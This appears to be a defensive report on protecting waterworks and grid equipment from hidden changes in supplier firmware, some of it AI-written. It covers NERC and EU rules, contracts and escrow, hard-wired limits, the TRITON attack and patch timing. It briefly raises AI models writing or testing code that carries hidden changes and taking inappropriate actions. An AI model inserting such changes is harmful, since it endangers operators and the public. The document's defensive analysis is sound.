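The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding rules for the North American power grid, which the US energy regulator, FERC, approves. One of them, CIP-010-4, requires utilities to verify the source and integrity of software before they install it. According to NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity*, the integrity check ensures that the software "has not been modified from its original obtained source". A change hidden in the supplier's original release passes both checks.

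Auditors are paying attention to this rule in 2026 because of concern about malicious software. Barragan's *Supply Chain Considerations* advises utilities in Texas to record every hash comparison and to have one person download the software and another approve it. Requiring two people makes it harder for a dishonest utility employee to install an altered file, but it doesn't stop an author at the supplier from hiding a change in the code.

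Another rule, CIP-013-2, requires utilities to have a written plan for managing risks from suppliers. A utility could use the plan to ask how a supplier checks AI-written code, but it doesn't have to verify the answer. In 2024, FERC proposed to make utilities validate what suppliers tell them. FERC (2025) dropped the proposal after utilities objected that they had little leverage over suppliers, that outside audits were expensive and that nobody knew what evidence would satisfy an auditor. FERC still said that accepting suppliers' answers without due diligence is a security risk, and encouraged utilities to validate the answers voluntarily.

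The group Secure the Grid wanted mandatory testing of imported equipment, partly to find backdoors, but FERC ruled that this was outside the scope of its proposal. Such testing would at least have been a check for hidden changes, though it could easily have missed one with a rare trigger.

FERC ordered NERC to make utilities reassess supply chain risks more regularly. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes an April 2026 draft that would require a utility to repeat its risk assessment before deploying a product if the last assessment was more than 24 months old, or 36 months for less critical systems. This would include spare equipment, which may sit in a storeroom for years. NERC has to finish the new rules by May 21, 2027, and they would take effect at least 18 months after approval.

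The standards also give old equipment some leeway. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) describes revised standards, due to take effect in 2028, that allow exceptions where a system can't meet a requirement. FERC was concerned that utilities would grant themselves these exceptions without oversight, so it ordered NERC to develop criteria and reporting requirements. The supply chain rules cover only the grid's high- and medium-impact systems. A waterworks can adopt the same rules, but NERC won't audit its compliance.

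The standard IEC 62443-4-1 comes closer to addressing changes hidden by an authorised author because it governs how suppliers develop industrial products. It requires them to review code, protect their development systems and signing keys, and have someone other than the developers run certain tests, so a second person should have a chance to notice a hidden change. But a certificate shows that the supplier has a sound process, and reviewers who follow one still miss things. The standard dates from 2018, before AI agents wrote industrial code. If one copy of a model writes the firmware and another tests it, the operator should ask whether the certifier counted that as independent testing.

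The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers will have to assess their products against its security requirements, declare that the products comply and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years (Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Some products also need an assessment by an outside body. Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027 (Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)).

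Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to submit a full notification. Under the law, severe incidents include those that introduce malicious code into a product, so a manufacturer that found a hidden change in its firmware would probably have to report it. It would also have to inform affected users.

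However, the manufacturer has to report only what it knows. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the Act doesn't require a search through old products. The reporting duty covers equipment sold before December 11, 2027, even if the manufacturer no longer supports it. That equipment is generally exempt from the Act's other duties unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A European waterworks may therefore rely for decades on controllers that never had to meet the Act's design requirements.

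The United States has moved in the other direction on software that federal agencies buy. Suppliers previously had to sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. This is also called attestation, but it is a company's statement about itself, unrelated to a device's signed measurements. In January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) cancelled the requirement, calling the processes behind it "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the form and may ask for a bill of materials in their contracts.

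Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway, and that SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. Losing the form probably matters little for hidden changes, because a supplier that didn't know about one could have signed the form in good faith.

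### Contracts and source escrow

Since the rules leave this gap, an operator has to use its contracts to demand evidence that the firmware contains no hidden changes. A supplier's promise isn't enough, because the supplier may not know about a change. A warranty might pay for the flooded floor, but it won't reveal the change.

The most useful evidence would be a report from an independent laboratory that has rebuilt each release and compared the hashes. The operator should also ask the supplier to name the AI models that wrote or reviewed the code and to promise to pass on any warnings about them. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend that suppliers of products containing AI disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions. Records of who built the software, such as those graded under SLSA, are easier to supply but don't show whether the source code is acceptable.

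Newag's lawsuit over the analysis of its trains suggests that a railway or waterworks should also secure a contractual right to have specialists of its choice analyse its equipment's binaries and to share the results with other customers. It should do so before signing the purchase contract, because a supplier will be much less willing to grant that right once a dispute has begun.

Source escrow can help with equipment that outlasts its supplier. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the operator under agreed conditions, typically if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Those conditions may not include a suspected hidden change, so the operator has to negotiate that separately. The deposit should also contain the compiler, the libraries and the build instructions.

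The agent should test the deposit by building it and comparing the result with the firmware the supplier ships. Otherwise, the waterworks may discover in 15 years that it has paid to store an incomplete or outdated copy. Escrow lets investigators establish later whether a hidden change was in the supplier's source on a given date, but it doesn't prevent the change, since any change in the source is also in the deposit.

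A small waterworks may get none of this from a large manufacturer. Power utilities told FERC that even validating suppliers' answers would be unduly costly and unmanageable. Many of them preferred a central place for sharing information about suppliers, and FERC saw potential value in that. Operators could also form a buying group, make access for a laboratory a condition of purchase, and split the laboratory's bill. A manufacturer that refused would then risk losing many customers instead of one.

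### Limiting the damage

The waterworks' float switch acts through the safety controller. An engineer could instead wire a float switch directly into the pump's electrical supply, so that it cuts the pump's power when water reaches it, whatever any program commands. This protection uses no firmware, so an adversarial author can't alter it by changing code. An overflow pipe also protects the tank without code, and it needs no electricity.

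Hard-wired limits suit simple dangers, such as too much water, pressure or speed. They are less useful when the danger is that something fails to happen. If a hidden change keeps a pump off during a fire, wiring that cuts power can't start it, so the waterworks also needs a low-water alarm that doesn't pass through the controller, and somebody to respond to it. Switches can also stick, so staff have to test them regularly.

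The alarm is useful only if people have time to act. Suppose the pump raises the tank's level by 10 percentage points an hour, and an independent alarm sounds at 90 percent. Staff then have an hour before the tank overflows. With a pump six times as fast, they have ten minutes, which may not be enough to drive to the site. A smaller pump or a larger tank can therefore help protect against hidden changes, though it is expensive to add later.

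Independent sensors matter because a compromised controller can report false readings, as happened when Stuxnet infected Natanz. A second level gauge should have its own cable and display, since a gauge that reports through the same PLC adds little protection. A meter on the pump's electricity supply can show whether the motor is running, whatever the control-room screen shows. In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest checking an AI's output against vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and against what staff can see, hear or smell. The same checks work for a controller that contains no AI.

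Staged installation means trying an update on a spare controller, then on one pump, and only later on the rest. This limits how much equipment a bad update can affect at once, even when the fault is an honest mistake. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a gradual release could have stopped the problem much earlier.

A trial protects less well against a change that waits for a particular condition. The Polish train 31WE-015 became inoperable from November 21 to December 1 and from December 21 to January 1. A 30-day trial would have overlapped with one of these periods only if it began between October 23 and January 1. That range covers 71 of the year's 365 days, so a trial starting on a random date would have had about a 19 percent chance of exposing the lock. Staff can set the clock forward on a spare controller and run through a whole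 year of dates, but they would still miss a trigger that depends on some other unusual input.

The waterworks also needs a way to return to the previous version. Some devices block older firmware as a security measure. Before the update, the operator should find out whether its controllers do this and, if so, keep a spare with the old version installed.

If all the software is suspect, people may have to run the plant by hand. In December 2015, intruders remotely opened breakers in Ukraine's power grid, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. Crews went to the substations and restored power within hours by operating the breakers manually. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A hand switch in a waterworks should likewise act directly on the pump's power supply. If it is wired only to a PLC input, starting or stopping the pump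 still depends on the program.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to operate systems manually. Regular practice can prevent this, but it takes time. A large chemical plant or power grid may also have too many fast interactions for people to control by hand for long. In such systems, the safety controller has to be dependable.

### When the safety controller is the target

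In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers were supposed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. The attackers' malware, now known as TRITON, could change what the controllers did while they were running. Someone who could disable the shutdown and also disturb the process could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

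In August of that year, some of the safety controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Investigators then found the malware. FireEye, which took part in the investigation, thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while they were still developing their attack. Nobody had discovered them after a similar shutdown in June. Nobody was hurt. In March 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

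In this case, the safety controllers moved the plant to a safe state when the attackers made a mistake, as they were designed to do. But the attackers had still gotten into the controllers. According to the published investigations, a physical key on the controllers had been left in the position that allowed programming. In another position, it should have blocked the attackers' changes.

The key would not keep an authorised author's hidden change out of the safety controller, because an engineer turns it to the programming position to install an approved update. So it makes sense to update the main controller and the safety controller at different times, with different people approving each update. For example, an engineer who has just altered the pump's logic shouldn't install new safety firmware on the same visit.

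Buying the safety controller from a different manufacturer can also help, as long as the two manufacturers don't rely on the same AI model. The operator can ask, but the manufacturers may not know which models their own suppliers use. A hard-wired limit behind the safety controller costs little and protects against both devices failing in the same way. This is practical for the pump, but much harder for a chemical process whose safe limits depend on several measurements at once.

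### How quickly to install updates

Operators disagree about how long to wait before installing an update, and both sides have good reasons. An unpatched flaw is a known danger. When US agencies warned about attacks on Siemens controllers in August 2026, they told operators to patch the controllers. A published update also helps attackers, who can compare it with the previous version to find the flaw it repairs. AI has made such work faster, as Forescout's 90-hour search for flaws shows, so operators probably have less time to patch than they used to.

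Operators have reason to wait before installing an update, because updates are also the easiest way for a hidden change to get in. Orion's customers received altered software by installing SolarWinds' signed updates. Even an update with no hidden change can stop a plant, and many plants can restart their controllers only during planned maintenance. Waiting also gives other people time to find problems. The xz backdoor was found after five weeks, so users who waited two months avoided it. But waiting two months would not have helped Orion's customers, since nobody found that change for about nine months.

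Suppose again that one update in 10,000 contains a hidden change, and that waiting a month would expose one in ten of those changes. Waiting then saves the operator from a hidden change once in 100,000 updates. If a hidden change and an exploited flaw would do equal damage, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of someone exploiting the unpatched flaw at this plant during that month is below one in 100,000. Nobody knows the true numbers, but the chance is almost certainly higher for a controller reachable from the internet during an active attack campaign. It may well be lower for a controller on an isolated network if exploiting the flaw requires opening the cabinet.

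The operator can often reduce the risk of delaying an update by disconnecting the controller from outside networks or blocking the affected function. Grid rules allow some delay. Fortress Information Security's *A Guide for Streamlining CIP-007 and CIP-010 Compliance* describes a limit of 35 days for utilities to discover a new security patch and another 35 to install it. The standard also accepts a dated plan for reducing the risk in place of installation. Utilities can use that time for a staged trial of the update.

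Operators should also get security fixes separately from new features. If a supplier combines them, the operator has to accept thousands of lines of unrelated code to repair one flaw, and a hidden change is easier to miss among them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates separately where that is technically feasible. Operators outside the EU can ask for the same in their contracts.

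The pump patch is not urgent. It fixes wear on a motor, not a security hole, so a month's delay adds only some extra wear. But no other waterworks is running the patch, so nobody else will discover a hidden change in the meantime. The delay is useful only if the staff use it to test the patch on a spare controller and check that the float switch still cuts the power.
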